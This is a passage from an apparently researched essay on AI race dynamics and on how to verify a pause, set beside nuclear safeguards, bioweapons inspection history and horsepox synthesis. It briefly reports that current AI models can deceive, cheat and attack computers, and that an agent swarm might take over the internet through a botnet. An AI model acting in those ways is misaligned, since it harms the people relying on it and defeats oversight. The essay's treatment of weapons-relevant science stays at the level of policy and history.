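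Both sides of the debate can cite this result, because a careful leader can take more care when its lead is longer, but also when it fears its rival less. The three researchers also found that teams in their model take more risks when they know more about everyone's capabilities, including their own. Openness about progress may therefore intensify a race if nobody has agreed to stop. Their model does not include the option of agreeing to stop.

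Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, disputes the idea that a country must race because its rivals might. In *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023), she compares AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person who sprints because others might sprint first can drown everyone. In a prisoner's dilemma, the usual model of an arms race, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but this no longer follows if the technology may destroy whoever builds it first.

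Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a country values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's at 0.25 and a catastrophe at 0. If the country stands aside, the rival has a 60 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, so standing aside is worth 0.15. If both race, they have a 20 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe and each is equally likely to win, so racing is worth 0.125. The country does better by standing aside, although it would much rather win. But if a race had a 40 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, racing would be worth 0.25 and the country should race. Grace's point therefore depends on how much danger the race adds.

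Gan's agreement game assumes a prisoner's dilemma, but he finds that at an 80 per cent risk the leader would at first rather stay paused than resume research in response to a rival who broke the agreement.

*Against Racing to AGI* (Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing to build artificial general intelligence raises the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and leaves safety researchers too little time. The paper also questions whether the winner could completely dominate the losers, and argues that cooperation, perhaps backed by deterrence, could bring most of the benefits at much lower risk. This is a good case against speeding up but a weaker one for stopping alone, because a country that stops alone has not yet obtained other countries' cooperation.

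The disagreement is partly about whether anyone would control the winning system. If people keep control, the politics of the country that built it could matter enormously, because a government could use the system to suppress opposition at home and threaten other countries. Those politics will hardly matter if people lose control. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Anyone who agrees with Wang should worry more about whether such a system should be built at all than about which country builds it first.

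Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. A slightly better model does not automatically bring military domination, which also depends on manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics. He also questions the assumption that Americans would still control their own AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh all of these.

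### Keeping the lead

Others accept that a race is dangerous but still want democracies to lead it. Like Drexler, they would widen that lead and use part of it for safety. In May 2026 Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028, one with a commanding American lead. The company argued that democracies already had far more compute than China and mainly had to avoid wasting that advantage. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

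Gan's results suggest that copying deserves at least as much attention as chip restrictions. Halving the rate at which the follower copies lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Halving the growth of its research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip restrictions, lengthens it only to 13.3. If the leader used the extra time for a longer pause, the risk would fall from 29 per cent to 18 per cent with copying halved, and to 24 per cent with growth halved. Gan leaves out what either policy would cost. A government can refuse a licence to export chips, but ideas are harder to contain because companies publish papers and sell access to their models, and their employees change jobs.

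The United States still relies heavily on restricting China's access to chips. Three days before President Trump met Xi Jinping on 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened the restrictions, including on chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent told CNBC that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead. He also said that Chinese buyers had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips they could still get under licence, because China was trying to build its own. If China succeeds, the restrictions will have strengthened its own research, which does not slow down as China catches up.

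A large lead leaves room for ordinary safety rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent. The article adds that most people who want to pause AI want a mutual pause. The campaign group PauseAI, for instance, asks for a treaty that China would sign too. Losing the lead is a strong objection to stopping alone, but few campaigners propose that. Critics who fear that a treaty would hand China the lead have to argue that China would cheat or refuse to sign.

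China may well refuse a suspension if the terms preserve a large American lead. A Chinese leader could object to an AI freeze on the same grounds Reagan gave for opposing a nuclear freeze, that it would lock in the other side's advantages. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American chip restrictions partly to a belief that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence would gain irreversible dominance. If Chinese leaders share that belief, they have as much reason to fear an American lead as Americans do to fear a Chinese one. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of treating its view of the rivalry as an article of faith and ignoring contrary evidence.

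### Amodei's plan for pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) tried to reconcile restraint with an American lead. He used "pacing" to mean that companies continue training and technical progress but take enough time to make their models safe and let outside evaluators confirm it. He gave two reasons for changing his mind that September. AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, which he thought had drastically sped up progress since the summer, and the break-in at Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

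Amodei thought that pausing in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack other computers, so researchers can now study these behaviors. He argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps, though he does not insist on the order:

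1. Companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. They would need government support for some of this, because it raises legal difficulties.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

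Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for its competitors.

Amodei wants another year or two, which would use up the whole American lead as he estimates it. Kumari (2026) notes in *AI slow down* that he accepts that the lead limits how far the democracies can slow down by themselves. If Gan is right about copying, a one-year lead might last two years, but the United States would have none left at the end. To get the time he wants and keep the lead, Amodei needs China to slow down too. Anthropic had already said in June that a real pause would need American and Chinese companies to stop together under verifiable rules (CNA, *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*, 2026).

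Amodei's description of China may make that harder. He calls the country authoritarian and a "grave danger", and defends export controls. In a reader's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci doubts that China would negotiate after such a description and suggests stressing what both countries stand to lose. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, as calling Amodei's essay an attempt to "curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

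### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Chinese officials have been more accommodating than the newspaper. On 24 September the Commerce Ministry announced that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI, as part of their trade talks, and that China would stay in close contact on follow-up work (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). When Xi visited the White House that month, he and Trump agreed to set up a system for warning each other of serious AI incidents and a separate "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

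Bessent said on 10 November that the US and Chinese governments would share methods of testing advanced models and try to avoid misunderstandings, while continuing to compete (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

Most recently, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said the next day that they had agreed AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. This goes further than Xi's 2024 agreement with Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA found that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement on AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that the two governments still have to decide which operations count as major.

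The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump said at his press conference that he and Xi had agreed to create some joint safety mechanisms, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*. But in Shenzhen he had also spoken against any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology.

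These agreements do not limit what either country may develop, so neither has had to risk its competitive position. The dialogue could still help prepare for a limit. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends using it to draft joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare verification measures. In July, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have a tariff truce to settle.

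## Why nuclear facilities can be inspected

If the United States and China agree on a limit, each will want to check that the other is keeping it. The usual model is nuclear inspection, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has carried out since 1962. In 2025 its inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field, at over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. Their work is much easier because every bomb needs material that is very hard to make.

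### The bottleneck

That material is plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations use fuel with 3 to 5 per cent, and bomb-makers want about 90. To raise the share, a plant passes uranium gas through thousands of spinning centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside reactors. To extract it, operators dissolve the spent fuel and separate the plutonium, working by remote control behind thick shielding because the fuel is so radioactive.

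The knowledge needed to design a bomb is much easier to get than the material. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. Within three years they had a credible design, but they would still have needed plutonium to build it.

This is why Drexler treated nuclear weapons as the exception to his argument about concealment. That exception is somewhat weaker now because enrichment plants have shrunk. The wartime American plant at Oak Ridge was half a mile long, whereas Iran fitted a hall for about 3,000 centrifuges inside a mountain at Fordow.

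### From declaration to swab

A country without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty agrees to declare all its nuclear material to the IAEA, along with the design of every plant that handles it. Inspectors visit a new plant to check that the builders followed the declared design, since an extra pipe could be used to remove material.

The operator then keeps accounts of its nuclear material. The opening stock, plus arrivals and minus departures, should equal the closing stock. At a power reactor, inspectors can count the fuel assemblies. Material is harder to check at plants that handle liquids and powders, because some of it sticks in the pipes and every measurement has an error. If a plant separated 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1 per cent, the accounts could be off by 80 kg even if nothing had been stolen.

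Seals and cameras monitor nuclear material between inspections. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, and electronic seals log each opening. Other devices count spent fuel as it leaves a reactor. Together they give the agency what it calls continuity of knowledge, so inspectors who have measured a container need not measure it again while the seal is intact.

Inspectors give at least 24 hours' notice of routine inspections at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week's notice elsewhere. They can make some visits without warning. They compare the plant's records with its stock, take measurements and check the seals. Sometimes they visit several plants at once, so that operators cannot lend each other material and have it counted twice.

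Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cloths and send the cloths to laboratories that can analyse single particles. Enrichment leaves traces that are hard to clean away, and their composition shows how highly enriched the uranium was.

Under the original agreements, routine inspectors could go only to agreed points in declared plants. The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in 1997, lets them ask to visit undeclared places too, usually at a day's notice. Countries that accept it must also report on related activities such as uranium mining. But countries can refuse to sign it, and Iran has never ratified it.

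### Turning "no cheating" into a number

No inspector can prove that a country has never cheated, so the IAEA set itself a narrower task. It defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material from which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded" (IAEA, 2022). That amount is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235) to contain 25 kg of uranium-235.

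The agency also needs to notice missing material in time. It estimates how long a well-prepared country would take to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb, and plans its inspections accordingly. The last column below gives the detection goals in the IAEA's 2001 glossary. Even then, the agency could relax the goals where it had found no sign of undeclared work, and it now adapts its plans to each country.

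| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Either material in spent fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched below 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

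Inspectors can now work out how much to check. To have a chance 1 − β of finding at least one tampered item in a store, they must measure about

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

- N is the number of items in the store.
- d is the number that a thief would have to empty to get a significant quantity.
- β is the chance of missing all of them.

Suppose a store holds 200 cans with 1 kg of plutonium in each. To take 8 kg, a thief would have to empty eight cans. Inspectors who measure 50 cans at random have about a 90 per cent chance of finding an empty one, and those who measure six have about a 20 per cent chance. The agency uses both of these detection probabilities, and one of 50 per cent. A thief could also take a little from many cans, so inspectors measure some cans more precisely.

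The weak point is the size of the significant quantity. Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”* that it is not the minimum needed for a bomb, though people often describe it that way. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA used that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an earlier proposal to cut the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, to 1 kg for plutonium.

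For the most dangerous materials, the detection goals also do not guarantee a warning in time. A country that removed plutonium metal the day after an inspection could have bomb parts in ten days, while the agency might not notice for a month. In the terms used earlier, *D* could exceed *B*, leaving no response window. The country would still need time to assemble the weapon, and few countries without nuclear weapons hold such metal. Still, safeguards on these materials work mainly by deterring countries that fear being caught.

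### Safeguards do not stop research

Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which campaigners sometimes cite as a precedent for halting research, protects every party's "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Safeguards apply to material and facilities, and scientists may go on studying reactors and enrichment. The Additional Protocol requires countries to report some research that involves no nuclear material, but does not forbid that research. A country may withdraw material from safeguards to power a submarine if it promises not to use the material in explosives.

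Suspensions of nuclear research have come from separate deals. In 2003 Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment, and the IAEA verified the suspension, partly by sealing equipment. Iran broke the seals and restarted its enrichment research in January 2006. That July the UN Security Council demanded a new suspension that explicitly included research and development, and Iran refused. The episode shows that inspectors can verify a halt to research when the research depends on large, known machines, but they had no comparable way to check what Iranian engineers were calculating.

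The strictest rules also apply only to countries that have agreed not to have nuclear weapons. The treaty's five nuclear-weapon states accept safeguards under "voluntary offers", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Each lists the facilities it is willing to open, and the IAEA chooses among them. The United States and China, the two of these states that matter most to an AI suspension, have therefore never accepted safeguards as strict as those the IAEA requires of Iran.

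### What inspectors missed and what they found

The system's worst detection failure was in Iraq. Inspectors regularly visited the nuclear centre at Tuwaitha in the 1980s and found the declared material in place, while scientists elsewhere on the site worked on enrichment. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers uncovered a programme that employed thousands of people. It relied partly on large electromagnetic machines of a type the Americans had used in the 1940s and most experts thought obsolete.

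After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also started a crash programme to make a bomb from reactor fuel that was under safeguards. It planned to remove the uranium between inspections, and might have succeeded if the war had not interrupted the plan. The detection goals are meant to help inspectors catch this kind of diversion.

The Additional Protocol was a response to these discoveries. Even the standard model of verification did not cover undeclared sites until then, 27 years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect and only after a near disaster.

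Inspectors in North Korea succeeded in detecting a discrepancy in the country's account of its plutonium. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took swabs and samples and measured the americium, which builds up slowly as plutonium ages and so shows when the plutonium was last purified. The results pointed to several operations over about three years, so North Korea probably had more plutonium than it admitted.

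In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, citing American satellite photographs. North Korea refused and announced the next month that it would leave the treaty. It postponed its departure until 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. Other governments had 14 years' notice that its declaration was false, but could not agree on a response that worked.

In Iran, outsiders supplied the crucial leads. An opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, and inspectors first visited it in February 2003. Swabs then found particles of highly enriched uranium, although Iran said it had not enriched any uranium. Iran blamed contaminated imported equipment, and later tests largely supported this. Swabs can therefore show that a country's declaration needs explaining without establishing who is at fault.

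Iran told the IAEA about Fordow on 21 September 2009, four days before the American, British and French leaders announced that they knew of it. Their intelligence services had watched the site for some time. Iran argued that it had to declare a plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The agency replied that Iran had already agreed to report new plants as soon as it decided to build them.

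Inspectors can also be more accurate than intelligence agencies. In March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq. The United States invaded within two weeks, and its own search afterwards found none either.

Inspections have therefore worked better at declared plants than at hidden ones, and detecting violations has gone better than responding to them. The record is also incomplete, since nobody can count violations that remain secret.

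### Iran since June 2025

Inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily until June 2025, although they had been losing track of parts of Iran's programme for years. In 2021 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, Rafael Grossi, warned that restricted access to monitoring equipment was eroding the agency's continuity of knowledge, in a statement quoted by the International Crisis Group.

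On 12 June that year the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month for their safety.

Inspectors returned to many of Iran's undamaged facilities in autumn 2025, but not to the bombed ones (IAEA, 2025). A framework for restoring inspections, agreed in Cairo that September, lasted until Iran declared it void on 20 November, according to the text of an IAEA report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak. A second war began in February 2026, and inspectors can now visit only the Bushehr power station.

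The IAEA last calculated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, and most of the work of enriching it to weapons grade is already done. The agency believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site (The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*), but it cannot confirm this. It has also lost track of about 8,600 kg of less enriched uranium (The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*). The agency has had no verified figure for about 17 months for material that it once aimed to check every month.

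There is also a plant at Isfahan that no inspector has ever seen. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due the next day, when the bombing began. The plant's exact location is still unconfirmed, according to *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026).

In its report of 13 November 2026, the International Atomic Energy Agency said it was "not able to conclude" that Iran had diverted none of its declared nuclear material (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). The agency did not know whether Iran had diverted any, and it did not find that Iran was building a bomb. Its board had voted 23 to 3 on 9 September to refer Iran to the Security Council, but Russia and China can veto any action by the Council. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Tehran of "stonewalling" (Murphy (2026),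 in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

Before the strikes, the inspectors' finding about the undeclared traces was a slow success for detection. Iran is now known to be refusing access, but nobody outside the country can say what has happened to the uranium.

### When will a country let inspectors in?

Most technology is dual-use, so that alone cannot explain why governments manage to limit some weapons and not others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, think the answer lies in what inspectors need to see. Two properties of a technology matter:

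- **How easily can an outsider tell military use from civilian use?** If the two look alike, inspectors need closer and more frequent access.
- **How deeply is the technology embedded in the economy and the armed forces?** If it is everywhere, inspectors will see a great deal that has nothing to do with the agreement, including commercial and military secrets.

Governments can manage one of these problems more easily than both. If military use is obvious, inspectors may only need to observe from a distance, even when the technology is widespread. A government can allow closer inspection if the technology is confined to a few sites, because inspectors would see little else.

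The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactor fuel or for bombs, so a photograph of the plant reveals little about its purpose. But inspectors can measure how enriched the uranium is. Enrichment also takes place in a small number of specialised plants, so a country can open them to inspectors without opening the rest of its industry.

Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspections can be dangerous even when they are feasible. An inspection must reveal enough to reassure the other side, but the same information may help that side attack. If no level of openness is both reassuring and safe, the two sides will keep arming, although both would be better off with a deal.

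One example is Iraq after the Gulf War. To find hidden weapons, UN inspectors had to investigate the security services that hid them and also protected Saddam Hussein. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on those services. By then Saddam had few weapons left to hide, but full openness could still have endangered him.

Iran now makes much the same argument. It accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for attacks, and its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, says Iran built underground sites because of the threat of such attacks (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)). In November the US State Department offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. Grossi had to assure Tehran that his inspectors would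 try to protect confidential information.

The agency can reduce the risk by encrypting its data and limiting who sees it, but it cannot remove the risk entirely, because an inspector who verifies a stock of uranium has to know where it is. A government would keep inspectors out whether it was hiding uranium to protect it from bombing or to build a bomb, and the agency could not tell from Vienna which it was doing.

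## Why small laboratories are hard to inspect

Biological weapons need no ingredient as rare as plutonium or enriched uranium. The bacteria that cause anthrax live in soil and infect cattle, and a factory that grows them for a weapon uses much the same tanks, nutrients and air filters as one that makes vaccines.

Germs also multiply, so records of how much a country holds are of little use. Given enough food and room, one milligram of bacteria that doubles every hour becomes about 17 kg in a day. A government could destroy its whole stock before an inspection, keep one vial in a freezer and regrow the stock afterwards. Nobody can set a "significant quantity" of anthrax, as the IAEA did for plutonium, because a country can start with almost any amount.

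### The Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its parties may not develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. This wording lets doctors work with anthrax, but it makes compliance depend on why a laboratory has it. The treaty did not provide for inspections, so a country that suspected another could only complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

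Around 1973, while governments were still ratifying the Convention, Soviet leaders began hiding a much larger weapons programme behind civilian institutes. Biopreparat, which ran most of these institutes, officially developed medicines and vaccines, and it did make some, which helped the disguise. According to Alibek, who became its deputy chief, Biopreparat grew to about 40 sites and more than 30,000 staff. Its scientists worked on viruses near Novosibirsk and on bacteria south of Moscow, and its plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could produce anthrax by the tonne.

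The armed forces also had their own laboratories, including one in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from it into the air, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away hospital records.

A Russian émigré magazine in West Germany reported the accident within months, and in March 1980 the US government asked Moscow to explain. Moscow repeated its claim that contaminated meat was to blame. American intelligence agencies did not believe it, but some independent scientists found it plausible, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had argued for Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969.

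Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue showing that the victims had inhaled the spores. Meselson took a team to the city in 1992 and 1993 to find out where each victim had been on the day of the leak. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military compound. The team published its map in 1994, 15 years after the accident.

The scale of Biopreparat remained secret until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, director of its Leningrad institute, defected to Britain. The British and American governments privately confronted Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. They saw equipment hard to reconcile with vaccine research, such as chambers for testing explosions, but their hosts denied everything. The experts could not prove what the sites were for, even though a defector had told them where to look and they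 were allowed inside.

In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk when the anthrax escaped, admitted that the weapons programme had continued in breach of the Convention. He also told a newspaper that the military had caused the outbreak. Alibek reached the United States the same year and described the programme in detail. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits stopped within a few years, and Russia has never opened its military laboratories.

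The admission came 20 years after the Convention was signed. Drexler expected a large secret project in a democracy to leak. The Soviet Union, where employees could not easily talk to a journalist or leave, hid a project involving tens of thousands of people for about 15 years.

### A clue in the shopping

UN inspectors in Iraq had much greater powers after the Gulf War of 1991. They could go almost anywhere, and that year they visited Al Hakam, the country's main biological weapons factory. Iraqi officials said it was a civilian plant and later claimed that it made animal feed, and the inspectors could not prove otherwise.

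The inspectors found a better lead in trade records. Foreign suppliers had sold Iraq about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraqi officials said that hospitals needed it to diagnose patients. But the hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so the supply would have lasted them almost two centuries. Iraq had also bought the medium in large drums, while hospitals buy it in small packs because it spoils once opened. The inspectors could not account for about 17 tonnes of it.

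In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin, but denied putting them into weapons. In August it admitted having done so, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan.

This is the closest biological inspectors have come to nuclear material accounting. It worked because Iraq had bought an implausible amount of growth medium from foreign companies that kept records. A country that made its own would leave no purchase records, and one that wanted a smaller stock could buy less. The inspectors also needed four years and powers that the Security Council had imposed on a defeated country.

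### The inspection protocol

The discoveries in Russia and Iraq led the Convention's parties to begin negotiating a system of inspections in 1995. By spring 2001 they had a draft protocol of about 200 pages. Each country would declare its most relevant sites, such as biodefence laboratories and vaccine plants. Inspectors would visit some of these at random, ask for clarification about others and investigate suspected violations at a party's request.

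The United States rejected the draft that July. American officials argued that inspectors would probably not catch a determined cheat, and that visits would put trade secrets and biodefence work at risk. Critics also worried about false accusations.

A hypothetical example shows how these objections reinforce one another. Suppose 5,000 laboratories and factories have suitable equipment, and five of them are making weapons. Inspectors flag four of those five, but they also flag 5 per cent of the innocent sites. They now have about 254 suspects, about 250 of them innocent. To clear the innocent sites, the inspectors would have to examine their strains, recipes and records, the things companies most want to protect. Vaynman and Volpe think inspection is difficult when military and civilian work look alike and when the equipment is spread throughout an industry, and both are true of biotechnology.

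A Pentagon agency had already tested how easily someone could hide a small germ factory. *Germs* (2001), by Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad, describes how the agency's team bought ordinary equipment on the open market, built a plant in the Nevada desert and made harmless relatives of anthrax bacteria. The project cost about $1.6 million, and the purchases attracted no attention. The experiment supports the American doubts about detection. The government had also kept it secret from the Convention's other parties, which may have been another reason to dislike inspections.

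Poorer countries had demands of their own. They wanted the protocol to help them acquire biotechnology for peaceful uses, which, as Hughes notes, also held up the talks. (Hughes describes the American decision as a withdrawal from the Convention, but the United States rejected only the protocol and is still a party.)

Supporters of the protocol replied that inspectors had been visiting chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997 without ruining the industry. They also argued that even imperfect inspections would make cheating harder, since cheats would have to maintain a convincing disguise. Iraq's changing story gives this argument some support. But the protocol's inspectors would have had far weaker powers than the UN's did in Iraq, and the 1991 visits to Biopreparat show how little inspectors can learn from a polite tour.

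The parties did not return seriously to verification until December 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the Convention. In December 2024 the group nearly agreed to create new bodies for scientific advice and assistance, but its rules require consensus and at least one country withheld consent. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with an AI verification system. The group did not finish by the end of 2025, as it had hoped, and has until the next review conference, due by the end of 2027. As of 2026, the Convention still has no inspectors.

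### Horsepox from purchased DNA

The Soviet programme needed large tanks to produce anthrax by the tonne. A weapon made from a contagious virus would require much less equipment, because the virus multiplies in the people it infects and they pass it on. Governments have therefore tried to keep the smallpox virus secure since they eradicated the disease, and the only known stocks are in two laboratories, one in Russia and one in the United States.

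In January 2018 a team led by the Canadian virologist David Evans described making horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from purchased DNA. *Synthetic viruses* reports that nobody had recorded a horsepox infection since the 1980s and that the virus may be extinct in nature. The team used a published genetic sequence, ordered the DNA in fragments from a commercial company and recovered live virus from cells in a laboratory. *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* reports that the work cost about $100,000 and took about six months, and that the main delay was waiting for the company to make the DNA.

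The same general method could produce smallpox. Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, conclude that synthetic biology could now probably produce any viral pathogen. They add that this undermines the policy of securing a dangerous virus by guarding the remaining samples.

Scientists disagree about how much skill the work required. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, published in June 2026, says that many molecular biologists could follow the published method. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits of the Synthesis* emphasises technical ability and tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and cannot easily write down. It also points out that smallpox differs more from horsepox than horsepox does from the virus for which researchers developed the tools. Even an experienced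 team might therefore need more time and money to make smallpox.

Publication may have reduced that difficulty. *Horsepox and the need for a new norm, more transparency* argues that the team showed others how to overcome obstacles that would have faced them. It quotes Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist who advises the World Health Organization on smallpox research, as saying that the team's paper contained things he would not have known how to do. Other virologists did not consider the work a major technical advance.

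Specifying who might do the work resolves much of this disagreement. The need for tacit knowledge is a serious obstacle for terrorists. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but when it sprayed anthrax over a Tokyo neighbourhood in 1993, it used a harmless vaccine strain and nobody fell ill. A government can hire experienced virologists, so lack of skill would do little to stop it from violating an agreement. Inspectors would have to find a few such people working in a room that looks like thousands of others.

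The horsepox project also was not subject to some controls that had worked on other research. An American company, Tonix Pharmaceuticals, paid for it in the hope of selling a safer smallpox vaccine, so no public funder could stop it by withholding a grant. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, doubted that the vaccine would be safer or find a buyer, since better vaccines already existed and the US government had said it did not want a new one. He thought independent experts should have weighed the risks and benefits beforehand.

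The DNA order was the most visible trace that the team left. After the horsepox paper, American officials and DNA suppliers began to consider stricter and more consistent checks on what customers order. Such checks resemble the search for growth medium in Iraq, but they can happen before anyone has made the virus. They work only while laboratories buy their DNA from suppliers that screen orders. A government could make its own DNA, and benchtop synthesisers may eventually let smaller groups do the same.

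### A factory on a desk

Molecular manufacturing would be even harder to inspect, if anyone could make it work. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) proposed "nanofactories", with tiny machinery fixed inside a box that could sit on a desk. They replaced his earlier idea of microscopic machines that copy themselves, which he now considered needlessly complex. A 10 kg factory would turn simple chemicals into 10 kg of products in a few hours or less, and the products could include parts for another factory.

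Research might need even less room. Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* calls a few cubic microns a large laboratory space for many purposes, and a cubic micron is about the volume of a bacterium.

The table compares a nanofactory with a uranium enrichment plant. The plant's figures are rough estimates, based on about 3,000 early centrifuges of the kind Iran first used. Everything in the last column is conjecture, because nobody has built a nanofactory.

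| | Enrichment plant | Nanofactory (all conjecture) |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | A large hall | A desktop |
| Power | Roughly 100 kilowatts or more | "Moderate", according to Drexler |
| Rare inputs | Uranium and specialised centrifuge parts | None; it would use common elements such as carbon and silicon |
| Emissions | Uranium particles that swabs can pick up | Mostly waste heat |
| Staff | Probably hundreds, including builders and suppliers | Perhaps one operator |
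| Time to build up a dangerous stock | About two years for one bomb, starting from natural uranium | Hours or days |

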